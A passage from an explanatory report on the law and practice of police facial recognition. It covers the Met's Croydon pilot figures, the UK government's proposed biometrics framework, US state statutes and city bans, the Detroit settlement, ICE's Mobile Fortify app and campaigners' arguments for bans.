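Both claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch has been seeking support for the appeal, and its *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* quotes Thompson's description of the technology as "stop and search on steroids". No appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

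Both cases concern live use. They therefore leave open how precise the rules must be for searches of custody photographs.

### The Croydon pilot in numbers

Police switched on the lamppost cameras at either end of Croydon's high street for 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past, and officers made 173 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, though regular shoppers may have passed the cameras many times.

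Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap, and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Another 37 arrests were for breaching court conditions. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras must have run for about 100 hours, scanning some 4,700 faces an hour.

The Met reported one false alert, after which officers spoke to the person briefly and let them go. This is a very good result, although one error is too few to establish a precise rate. The published figures also omit the size of the watchlists, the total number of alerts and the number of wanted people who walked past unrecognised. Without that last number, nobody can calculate what share of the wanted people who passed the cameras were recognised.

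A correct match can also lead to a stop without an arrest. According to the Home Office, the technology led police to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival. They arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. The other 79 stops don't count as errors, so accuracy figures can't show whether they were justified. That depends on why police were looking for people who might be complying with every condition.

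### Did the cameras reduce crime?

During the pilot, recorded crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent. These figures are consistent with a benefit from the cameras. Arresting 173 people may have prevented some offences, and other people may have stayed away because they feared being recognised.

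But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from the effects of other changes. The Met gave no figures for a similar area without cameras, so crime in Croydon might have fallen as much without them. The force had chosen Croydon partly because it was a hotspot, and unusually high crime in an area often falls without any intervention. Specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were also on the street during operations, and their presence may have deterred offenders. Some offenders may have moved elsewhere.

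The cameras ran for only about 2 percent of the hours in those six months, so most of any benefit would have had to come from the arrests or from deterrence that lasted after officers switched the cameras off.

The Met could test this with the hexagons it already uses. It could pair hotspots with similar crime rates, randomly choose one in each pair to get cameras, and give both the same number of officers. It could then check crime in neighbouring hexagons to see whether offenders had merely moved there.

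The Met is expanding its use of facial recognition without waiting for such a trial. It plans to use lamppost cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 and extend them across the city from 2027. It has not capped the number of locations and is discussing funding with local business groups, according to Local Government Lawyer (2026). The Home Office also planned to increase the number of live-camera vans from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. The Met credits the technology with more than 2,000 arrests since the start of 2024.

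### Street checks and immigration enforcement

In November 2026, the Met began a trial in which 100 officers use handheld devices to scan faces on the street (Big Brother Watch, 2026). The High Court approved the policy for live cameras, so its judgment does not establish that the rules for handheld searches are precise enough. The Framework's authorisation rule for live use would also cover handheld searches.

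The Home Office has also set out a policy for using live facial recognition in administrative immigration enforcement. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports criticism from Big Brother Watch and from Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain. Narita warned that errors in records could lead to people being wrongly flagged.

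Better software would not solve that problem. If the Home Office's records wrongly show that a woman has no right to remain, the camera may identify her correctly and still send officers to her by mistake. A second examiner comparing the two photographs would confirm the match. To prevent the mistake, someone would have to check her immigration status before she went on the watchlist, and again before officers acted on the match.

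This use also fits poorly with Principle 1.1 of the Framework, because a person whose permission to stay has expired is not necessarily a criminal or a "person of interest". The Home Office could call everyone on its list a person of interest, but then the rule would have little effect.

### The plan for a new law

The government consulted the public from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office had said in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that it would respond within 12 weeks, but the response took almost nine months. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the department received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 separate emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion.

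For a more representative picture, the government used a survey that asked 3,920 adults in England and Wales about their awareness of the technology, the uses they found acceptable and their concerns. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) concludes from the survey, the consultation and other discussions that the public supports a specific law.

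The Met's commissioner says around 80 percent of Londoners support the force's use of facial recognition. In a survey by Face Int, a facial recognition company, 66 percent of Londoners called it a step towards a surveillance society. A person could reasonably hold both views, so the limits the public would accept can't be inferred from either figure.

The government's response, published on 4 November 2026, proposed a statutory framework that would give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties when they use biometric technologies. The new watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards, seeking an injunction in extreme cases. The government would consult the watchdog when writing the binding code of practice, and would write a separate code for businesses such as shops.

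Police would also have to use technology that had been rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. The earlier tests of the national database software show that an algorithm can look fair at one threshold and very unfair at another.

The new law would also make clear that police may use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and guided by intelligence, and when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". If enacted in those words, the last condition would exclude very little, because wanted people could be present on almost any busy street in London. The Met's third use case already sets a higher standard by requiring specific intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place.

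It is also unsettled how serious an offence must be to justify using facial recognition. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use the technology to find someone with an outstanding parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. That uncontroversial example doesn't settle whether police could use it for shoplifting or a missed court date, where Parliament would have to draw a line.

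### What remains undecided

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plan but identified gaps in it. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular technology was effective and acceptable. He also asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the Act and which it would leave to the code. Ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act, so a limit on watchlists, for example, would be more secure in the Act.

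Webster questioned whether the new body would have enough money, expertise and power to audit the police. He had seen differences in practice between forces during recent live deployments. In May, an MP had asked the government to have all forces publish consistent data on live use, and Jones replied by pointing to the coming law (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026)).

The ICO, the data protection regulator, also responded to the consultation (*Home Office consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, 2026). Webster called for clear coordination between the new body and other regulators. The case for this is strong because the ICO learned of the bias in the police database software more than a year after police leaders did.

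Campaigners broadly wanted a law, but they objected to expanding the use of facial recognition before one was passed. Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread among police and businesses without specific legislation. Eleven civil society groups, including Liberty and Justice, published a list of minimum protections in May. Liberty later called on the Met to pause its use of live facial recognition until safeguards were in place, according to Westminster Extra's *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*.

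The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not introduced by 17 November 2026, and there was still no sign of the bill by early December. On 25 November a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology, which will examine whether the technology delivers the promised benefits (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)). Even after a bill passes, the government will have to set up the new body and work with it to write the code. The West End cameras will probably be in use well before then. The plan covers England and Wales. Scotland is at least two years away from a statutory framework for live facial recognition.

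### How does the plan compare with the Framework?

The new body could provide the outside enforcement the Framework lacks. A British inspector could ask a police force to complete the Framework's questionnaire and then ask for evidence to support its answers.

| | Met policy and current law | Government plan | The Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of live use | Senior officers | No independent approval announced | Independent authority, or notice within 24 hours if urgent |
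| Bias testing | General equality duty | Independent testing required | Independent test before deployment |
| Checks on compliance | Courts and existing regulators | New oversight body | Self-assessment; outside audit "if possible" |
| Response to a breach | Court ruling or regulatory action | Injunction in extreme cases | No penalty |

The Framework is stricter on approval, because the Met authorises its own live deployments. Months later, an inspector can criticise a badly chosen location or an overlong watchlist, but police will already have scanned the crowd. Similarly, an injunction could prevent the next deployment, but would not help anyone officers had already stopped by mistake.

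The government also hasn't explained what the new body could do about ordinary breaches, such as reusing a watchlist or failing to publish results. A court is unlikely to ban a force from using facial recognition over one late report. The body would need lesser powers, such as binding orders to correct a fault, or forces might learn that only the worst failures have consequences.

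## What limits apply in the United States?

The United States has no federal statute that specifically governs police face searches, while Britain at least plans a national law. The Congressional Research Service made this point about the United States in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *US election rolls over unresolved biometrics oversight debates*, and in May 2026 the agency still treated regulation as a decision for Congress. One pending bill would require police to submit their software to NIST for yearly accuracy and bias tests. As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed neither that bill nor the proposed federal moratorium.

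General law still applies. Police need probable cause to arrest someone, which is why a federal judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over an uncorroborated match proceed. Discrimination is harder to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology and Law Enforcement* explains that a claim of racially selective policing must show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. That test doesn't fit software well, because a Black woman whom police wrongly matched at a badly chosen threshold would have to show that somebody meant to discriminate.

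Most specific rules therefore come from states and cities. The Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* counts 35 states without clear, binding standards for police. The other states use different combinations of rules.

### Approval by a judge

Montana has one of the strictest approval rules. Its statute, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, requires police to get a warrant before they run a search, with probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in the picture committed, witnessed or was the victim of a serious crime. A court order is enough if they only want to find a missing person or identify a dead person. If someone faces an imminent threat, police may search first, but they must obtain a warrant within 24 hours and stop immediately if the judge refuses.

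The Framework's 24-hour rule requires only notice to an independent authority, and only for live use. The Framework doesn't call for outside approval of ordinary searches of recorded images.

Massachusetts also involves a judge but sets a lower standard. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Facial recognition searches; requests; valid purposes; documentation; reporting; exceptions*, police need a court order based on reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be "relevant and material" to a criminal investigation. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Why We Need Stronger Legal Protections* calls this "a far lower standard" than a warrant. Local police also can't run the search themselves and must send their request to the state police, the motor vehicle registry or the FBI.

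The state publishes every request, and the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists 45 requests to the state police in 13 months, 37 of them under a court order. Fourteen searches produced a possible match. Judges' approval evidently did not confine the technology to serious crimes. More than half of the requests concerned theft or fraud, including one case of shoplifting and one of card skimming at a cash machine, and only three concerned murder or rape.

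The law may have reduced the number of searches, however. Before the law, the motor vehicle registry alone ran hundreds of searches a year for local, state and federal agencies, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Facial Recognition & COPLINK at the Northampton PD*. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure includes searches for immigration agencies, while the later one counts only requests to the state police.

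According to Counsel Stack's *Use for surveillance, real-time identification, or persistent tracking* (2026), police in Washington State need a warrant or court order to use facial recognition for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification or persistent tracking, unless the situation is too urgent to wait for one. Less intrusive uses, such as the cash-machine search, would not need either.

Whether the museum search would be legal depends on how each state's law defines what it regulates. The Montana Legislature's *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* (2025) bans continuous facial surveillance outright, and its *Definitions* (2025) includes scanning stored video to identify the faces in it. The museum search might therefore be illegal even with a warrant. The definition ends with the words "without a particularized suspicion of a specific target", which would exempt the search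 if they apply to stored footage, but they may apply only to passive monitoring. Massachusetts law seems not to cover the search at all, because it regulates comparisons between an unidentified person and pictures of identified people, whereas the museum investigators start with a known suspect and look for him among strangers.

### Only for serious crimes

Principle 2.4 of the Framework leaves lawmakers to decide which crimes justify a search. The Maryland General Assembly did so in *Criminal Procedure* (2024), which took effect on 1 October 2024. Police there may use facial recognition to investigate violent crime, human trafficking, child abuse, hate crimes, stalking, certain weapons offences and a few others, including aggravated cruelty to animals.

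Ordinary theft and fraud are not on the list, so Maryland police could not normally run the cash-machine search. A detective could argue that a prolific gang of card thieves falls under the broadest category, which covers criminal acts that present "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security".

Maryland also bans live identification and searches based on sketches. Police may compare a picture only with driving-licence photographs and mugshots, unless they have an agreement with the owner of another database about how the owner collects its images. This rule is weaker than Principle 6.3, which rules out databases containing images collected without a legal basis. A Maryland force could apparently use a database of scraped photographs if the owner signed a suitable agreement.

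The Security Industry Association supports Maryland's law. In *Maryland Set to Enact Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024), it called the law a carefully crafted compromise whose core provisions match the association's own principles. Voluntary principles and legislation can evidently converge, at least when the legislation still lets police use the industry's technology.

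Maryland police forces must publish annual figures on their use of facial recognition. The Montgomery County Police Department's *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report* records 71 searches and 26 leads in a county of about a million people. Robbery accounted for 29 searches and homicide for 17. Two concerned drug laws, although the only drug offence on Maryland's list of eligible crimes is importing fentanyl. The report doesn't explain those two searches, which may have been lawful, but publishing them allows residents to ask about them.

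The figures are less useful for judging accuracy or bias. They don't show how many leads were wrong, and the department recorded race as unknown for 18 of the 26 people identified as leads. Following Principle 9.2 wouldn't reveal the number of wrong leads either.

Maryland's list of eligible crimes could grow under the Maryland General Assembly's *Law Enforcement* (2026), a bill that would authorise searches for certain crimes when a camera on the outside of a home captured the image. Maine avoids a long list by relying mainly on the possible sentence. Under the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021), a crime counts as serious if it carries a year or more in prison, and some lesser offences also qualify. Police still need probable cause to believe that the person in the picture committed the crime. Maine's definition covers more property crime than Maryland's list, but lawmakers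 don't have to revise it whenever they create an offence.

### No arrest on a match alone

Maine has enacted a version of the Framework's leads-only rule, under which a match "does not, without other evidence," justify an arrest, search or seizure. Neither rule specifies what counts as other evidence, so police might rely on a line-up that includes the person the software suggested.

Maryland's wording is better because it requires the additional evidence to be "independently obtained". A defence lawyer could argue that a line-up fails this test if the suspect was in it only because the software chose him. Maryland also bars police from telling a witness beforehand that software identified the suspect. This removes one source of pressure, but the witness may still pick the suspect because he looks like the offender.

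Maryland's law may have a gap because it regulates software used "by or at the direction of" a police agency. The false match that led Maryland detectives to Kimberlee Williams came from an unknown person on an email list. If that person ran the search without being asked, the detectives could argue that the law didn't apply.

Virginia goes further for its campus police. A law passed by the Virginia General Assembly bars them from including a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, so they must rely entirely on other evidence. One drawback is that a judge who never learns of the match can't ask whether a witness identification depended on it.

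### Telling the defendant

Defendants can challenge a facial recognition search only if they know about it. The Washington State Legislature's *Disclosure to criminal defendants* requires agencies to disclose their use of facial recognition on a defendant "in a timely manner prior to trial". The Montana Legislature's *Disclosure to criminal defendants* (2023) uses the same words. Principle 3.5 lets police withhold this information to protect an investigation, which neither state provision allows. But Principle 3.5 also covers witnesses and people in custody who are never charged. Many American defendants plead guilty, so disclosure shortly before trial may come too late for them.

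Maryland requires more detail from prosecutors, who must name the software and databases and hand over all results that led to further investigation. The defence would therefore learn how the police found its client, but not necessarily who else was on the candidate list, even if detectives ignored someone with a higher score.

### A minimum test score

The Framework calls for independent testing but sets no pass mark. Virginia law requires the State Police's software to find the right person at least 98 percent of the time on a relevant NIST dataset, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. Vendors must also supply independent assessments every year. The Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* applies the same standard to software for other police forces in the state.

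Virginia's 98 percent requirement limits missed matches, but someone worried about false accusations needs a limit on false matches. On the British laboratory's photographs, the Cognitec software would have met a 98 percent requirement at a threshold of 0.80, even though its false positive rate at that threshold was far higher for Black women than for white people. Virginia's second condition should catch such a gap, but "minimal" has no numerical definition, and a vendor could choose to compare groups only on true positives.

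A Virginia law that took effect in 2021 barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature explicitly authorised it. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported that lawmakers voted to lift the ban eight months later. The new act, in LegiScan's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), lets police run a search when they reasonably suspect the person of a crime, a lower standard than Maine's probable cause. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *FRT Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements* lists 1 July 2026 as the authorisation's expiry date, and it is unclear whether lawmakers have extended it.

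### Which rules can a defendant use?

Police have more reason to follow a rule if breaking it can lose them a conviction. Maryland's law is the strongest on this point. If police break its limits on facial recognition searches, prosecutors generally can't use the match or any evidence derived from it. For example, if officers unlawfully identify a man from a picture, then search his apartment and find stolen goods, the goods may be inadmissible too. A judge can still allow some derived evidence at early stages, such as a warrant application. Prosecutors can't use a match as evidence at trial even if the search that produced it was lawful.

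Maine and Montana also exclude unlawfully obtained facial recognition data and require police to delete it. Their laws are less clear on whether the stolen goods would be excluded, because they refer to data from the software and do not expressly mention everything police find afterwards.

| Rule | Example | Nearest principle in the Framework | What can a defendant do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval | Montana | 2.6, for live use only | Ask the court to exclude the data |
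| List of serious crimes | Maryland | 2.4 | Ask the court to exclude the match and most evidence derived from it |
| No arrest on a match alone | Maine | 1.1 | Challenge the arrest or warrant |
| Notice | Washington | 3.5 | Ask the court to order disclosure |
| Minimum test score | Virginia | 4.2 and 5.1 | Question the software's reliability, but a state office decides on approval |

State laws may grant rights without stating a remedy. The section headings in the Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020) cover testing, training, human review and disclosure, but not penalties or private lawsuits. The Massachusetts section does not specify what happens if police search without an order. A defendant in either state would have to rely on general rules of evidence and procedure. In October 2025, a committee backed the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations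 of the special commission* (2025), a bill that would replace the Massachusetts section.

Other duties depend mainly on the agencies themselves. Police agencies in Maryland audit their own compliance every year. In Montana, the state's criminal intelligence section designs the audits, according to the Montana Legislature's *Audit -- reporting* (2025). An officer who breaks the rules in Maine or Montana "may" face discipline, so the employer decides whether to impose it.

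Maryland's public defender can demand a police force's audit. Unlike the Framework, Maryland law also lets anyone sue to compel compliance, which presumably includes completing the audit.

### Do city bans work?

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston and several smaller cities followed. A ban doesn't require a judge's approval, a list of eligible crimes or an accuracy test, but officers can get around it by asking someone else to run the search.

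The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the city's ban. The department said none had produced a match. The requests appear to have broken San Francisco's ordinance, which also covers information from other agencies' software. Five known requests in five years is very few for a city of that size, although the count excludes any unrecorded requests. Police in Austin, Texas, which had adopted a ban in 2020, received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

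Massachusetts addresses this problem in its statewide law, which lets police receive evidence from someone else's face search only if no public agency knowingly solicited it in breach of the rules. Maine's exemption for evidence related to a specific crime has no such condition, so police there might lawfully ask a neighbouring force for that evidence.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, when the council let police request searches in violent crime cases. Politico examined 15 searches from the first year under the new rules. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. This small sample gives little support to the idea that the ban had held back many investigations.

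Police then went beyond the relaxed rules. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that for two years officers had received live alerts from a private camera network that scanned faces in the street, although the ordinance allowed searches only for particular suspects. The police chief had paused the alerts the month before. The council could not easily have detected the practice from the force's search records, because a private organisation ran the cameras and software.

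There is no good evidence on whether city bans raised crime or prevented wrongful arrests. Cities that banned the technology differ from those that kept it in many other ways, and several banned it in 2020, when the pandemic and a nationwide rise in murders would have hidden any effect. Too few wrongful arrests after face searches are publicly documented to compare cities.

### The Detroit settlement

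In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to restrict police use of facial recognition rather than ban it. Its police agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, and not to put a person the software suggests in a line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.

Detroit's rule addresses the mistake in Williams's case better than any of the state laws. In a typical state, police can take a match to a witness and then argue about whether the witness's identification corroborates it. In Detroit, they need other evidence before they approach the witness. Suppose the software matches a man to the suspect in a shop theft. Detectives might first establish that his car was near the shop, or that he had tried to sell the stolen watches. If they find nothing, there should be no line-up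 and so no misleading identification.

The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could identify people who never learned that a facial recognition search had led to their arrest. The Framework does not require a comparable review of old cases.

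A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028. Williams's lawyers can therefore ask the court to enforce it, which no one can do with the Framework, but other defendants probably can't. Someone whom Detroit police arrest in breach of the agreement could cite the breach to challenge the officers' conduct or their claim of probable cause, but the agreement would not by itself make the evidence inadmissible.

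Little is publicly known about whether Detroit police are complying with the settlement. The arrests of Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff all happened before it, so they aren't evidence either way. Published audit results and the number of leads that police dropped for lack of independent evidence would be much better evidence of compliance than the absence of a new scandal.

### Federal agents with phones

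None of these rules does much to restrain federal agents. Montana's definition of a law enforcement agency covers only state and local bodies, and Maine's law applies to state, county and municipal government. The Constitution generally bars states from regulating how federal agencies do their work, so a state couldn't solve this by rewriting its definitions.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agent photographs a person's face and the app sends the picture to a Customs and Border Protection system, which compares it with many others. The border agency also uses this system to check travellers at airports. ICE doesn't have to let people opt out, and its agents try to scan citizens as well as foreigners. In a Minnesota lawsuit, a US citizen claims that agents detained him after repeatedly trying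 to scan his face.

ICE keeps each photograph for 15 years, while Customs and Border Protection keeps a citizen's picture for no more than 12 hours. An American photographed at an airport checkpoint by Customs and Border Protection therefore has far stronger protection than one whom ICE photographs on the street outside, even though both agencies use the same software.

The Framework's rules on live use would cover these street searches, but no federal statute imposes similar rules on ICE. ICE could adopt such rules as internal policy, but it could also change them without congressional approval.

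Internal controls at other federal agencies have been slow to develop. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, recommended that agencies track which outside facial recognition systems their staff use and assess the risks (GAO, 2021). By March 2026 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had still not assessed the risks. GAO can report that failure and keep the recommendation open, but it can't order the bureau to stop running facial recognition searches.

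States control their own driving licence photographs, so a state could refuse to search them for immigration agents. The Massachusetts registry used to run such searches. Refusing would protect residents from searches that depend on state records, but it would not stop Mobile Fortify, which searches pictures the federal government already holds.

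## Why do campaigners want bans, and what is the reply?

State laws do little to restrain the immigration agents who scan faces with Mobile Fortify, so campaigners have taken their objections to the federal government. In November 2025 a coalition that included the ACLU, Amnesty International USA and EFF urged the Department of Homeland Security to suspend the app immediately, according to CADE's *Coalition warns DHS that ICE’s Mobile Fortify facial recognition app poses serious*. Some members want much more, including EFF, which would stop police from running even the cash-machine search.

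### Four demands

EFF wants to end all government use of facial recognition. In February 2026, it called government face surveillance "fundamentally harmful", even if strictly regulated or perfectly accurate. Fight for the Future's *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026) describes the technology as "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". According to EFF, Big Brother Watch has led the campaign to end government use in Britain. EFF joined that call in 2022.

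La Quadrature du Net campaigns for a ban in France. Its response to the BriefCam revelations, *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law*, rejected such software but said the government should at the very least give police a clear legal basis for using it in judicial investigations.

Some calls are narrower and would ban only identification in public places. EFF reports that in April 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. In a non-binding resolution, the European Parliament backed a similar ban on police use. Other proposals would ban only live use, or suspend use of the technology until governments meet certain conditions.

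| Demand | Who supports it | Cash-machine search | Live cameras in the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| End all government use | EFF, Fight for the Future | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban identification in public places | European Data Protection Supervisor | Depends on whether the ban covers recordings | Forbidden |
| Ban live use only | Maryland's legislature; the EU, with exceptions | Allowed | Forbidden |
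| Moratorium | UN human rights office, for public places; Liberty, for the Met's live cameras | Depends on the moratorium's scope | Suspended |

Campaign groups often accept less than they ultimately want. EFF supports a bill that would stop only two immigration agencies from using facial recognition, and calls the bill "a great place to start". The ACLU endorsed a federal moratorium (ACLU, 2021), but it also represented Robert Williams in the case that led Detroit to restrict face searches without banning them.

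### The UN human rights office's conditions

In a 2021 UN report on privacy, the UN human rights office formally recommended a moratorium. States could lift it only after authorities had met conditions on privacy, accuracy and discrimination, and after states had carried out a set of recommendations from an earlier UN report.

Elsewhere in the report, the office says states should suspend technology such as live facial recognition until it is certain that its use "cannot violate human rights". This condition is much harder to meet, because an officer can misuse even accurate and well-regulated software. Taken literally, the condition could turn the moratorium into a permanent ban.

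The World Economic Forum and its partners, which include the UN body UNICRI, summarise the formal recommendation in their introduction but leave out the condition about the earlier report. They then propose rules for police use without discussing whether any force has met the UN's conditions. The two positions are partly compatible, because the Framework mainly concerns searches of recorded images and the moratorium concerns public spaces. But they overlap in cases such as the museum search, which uses recordings from a place open to the public.

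### The federal moratorium bill

In September 2026 five Democratic members of Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the bill would stop federal agencies from using systems that identify people by their face, voice, gait or other permanent physical characteristics. It would also bar federal spending on such systems. Courts could not admit information that agencies collected in breach of the law. People whose data an agency used unlawfully could sue, and state attorneys general could enforce the law.

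Congress can't simply order state police to stop using facial recognition, so the bill would require states and cities to adopt similar moratoriums to receive certain federal grants, including some for law enforcement. Maryland might lose grants despite its strict law, because that law still lets police use facial recognition to search for suspects in serious crimes.

The bill would work much like a ban, although its sponsors call it a moratorium. Only a later act of Congress could lift the moratorium, and the bill includes no accuracy or privacy test that would oblige Congress to vote. VICE's *Congress Introduces a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition Indefinitely* made the same point about the 2021 version.

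The bill has little chance of passing soon. An earlier version stalled before its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. They tried again in 2023. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when all pending bills lapse. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Those bills dealt with other risks, but the opposition to them suggests that a ban on a tool police already use would also be hard to pass.

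Two related bills take different approaches. The Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) announced the first in February. It covers only ICE and Customs and Border Protection, and would make both agencies delete the data they had collected for biometric identification.

The *Get the Flock Out of Our Communities Act* (Tlaib, 2026) would ban automatic licence-plate readers as well as facial recognition. Agencies could neither use such systems nor ask for information from them, which would address the practice of asking a neighbouring force to run a banned search. They would also have to delete their existing data within seven days, which would protect the privacy of people in the files but might destroy records that a wrongly arrested person needs for a lawsuit.

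### Anonymity in public

A police officer on a busy street doesn't know most people's names, but facial recognition could identify them. The United Nations report argues that remote recognition greatly increases the state's ability to identify and track people, and makes it harder for them to go about their lives unobserved. Improving accuracy would not answer this objection, because a more accurate system would leave people with less anonymity.

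In a letter published by EPIC (2025), a coalition argues that ICE's use of Mobile Fortify would be "just as disturbing" if the app were perfectly accurate. An agent who points a phone at a stranger can reportedly use the app's "Super Query" to retrieve data about the person's vehicles and addresses. The government also keeps the photographs of citizens when there is no match, according to the ACLU of Maine.

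Defenders of police use can reply that most searches don't identify bystanders. The World Economic Forum and its partners wrote in 2022 that post-event searches were by far the most common use. In the cash-machine case, police search for the thief, and the customers before and after him stay anonymous.

The reply is weaker for live cameras and for the museum search, in which police process every visitor's face. If police ran the same kind of search on a month of recorded footage from every camera in a city, they could work out where their suspect had been each day. A ban on live use alone would still allow this.

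The United Nations report also says states should consider the combined effects of their surveillance measures and take stock of the surveillance they already have before adding more. The Framework's principles do not require this. A force could show that each of 500 searches had a single specific goal without considering what the searches revealed together.

### Staying away from protests

EFF fears that police would be tempted to fly a drone over a demonstration and identify the crowd. It says South Wales Police already used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest against an arms fair in March 2018. The watchlist included 508 people wanted for arrest and six who had been "involved in disorder" at the previous event, and police made no arrests.

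American campaigners report more recent cases. The ACLU of Wisconsin says agents have used Mobile Fortify on peaceful protesters and legal observers in Minneapolis and Chicago. The ACLU's *Tell Congress* describes an ICE officer who photographed a woman as she lawfully recorded him, then told her she was going into a "domestic terrorist" database.

These reports are evidence that police and immigration agents scan protesters, but not that people stay at home as a result. People who stay away leave no record, so the effect is hard to measure. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch says she avoids protests where police use the cameras, but she is a leading opponent of the technology and may not be typical. Comparing attendance at similar marches with and without announced cameras would give better evidence.

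The main reply is that some people commit crimes at protests and police have good reason to look for them. In the Framework's riot scenario, police search only for a man filmed attacking officers. The Security Industry Association, which opposed the 2021 moratorium bill, pointed to the identification of people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to SecurityInfoWatch.

Peaceful marchers have little to fear if police search only for violent offenders, but they can't check whether police do so. Russian police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin over a minor breach of protest rules. The Framework makes a general commitment to peaceful assembly, but marchers would have more assurance if a judge had to approve every face search linked to a demonstration and the reason had to be published later.

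### How uses spread

South Wales Police first used live facial recognition in June 2017, during the week of a football final, and nine months later used it at the arms fair protest. Such expansion is easy because a force that already has the cameras and software can add a new use at little extra cost. The UN human rights office raised this risk, often called function creep, in a 2022 report that repeated its call for a moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *UN human rights office warns biometrics and digital ID among surveillance tools*.

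New Orleans police may have expanded their use of live facial recognition alerts after officially stopping. The ACLU says emails released to an activist show that the alerts continued despite the city's law and the reported pause.

A country that first allows face searches for murder may have good reasons to add rape, so expansion is not always abuse. The main concern is who decides. Under Principle 2.4 of the Framework, laws or policies should list the permitted crimes. If a legislature writes the list itself, it can debate each addition. Maryland's legislators, for example, would have to pass the bill on home cameras before police could use the searches it authorises.

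New Orleans had such rules, but its police went beyond them. A ban might not have lasted either, since New Orleans and Virginia had already relaxed theirs.

### Unequal errors

IANS reports that sponsors of the federal bill say the software may misidentify Black, Brown and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. That is a maximum, not a typical figure. In the British test of Cognitec's software, the gap in false positives between Black and white people was more than a hundredfold at one threshold and disappeared at a higher one. The size of the problem therefore depends on the product and how police set it up.

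Cognitec replied to the movement for bans in 2020 by arguing that "racial biases are a human condition" and that developers can train algorithms to avoid them, according to Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics ban in Boston for local government use*. The later British test makes this claim less convincing.

Better software would solve only part of the problem. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a search using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Where police put the cameras also matters. Suppose a system wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000, whatever their race. If 90,000 Black people and 10,000 white people walk past it, police should expect about nine false alerts for Black people and one for white people.

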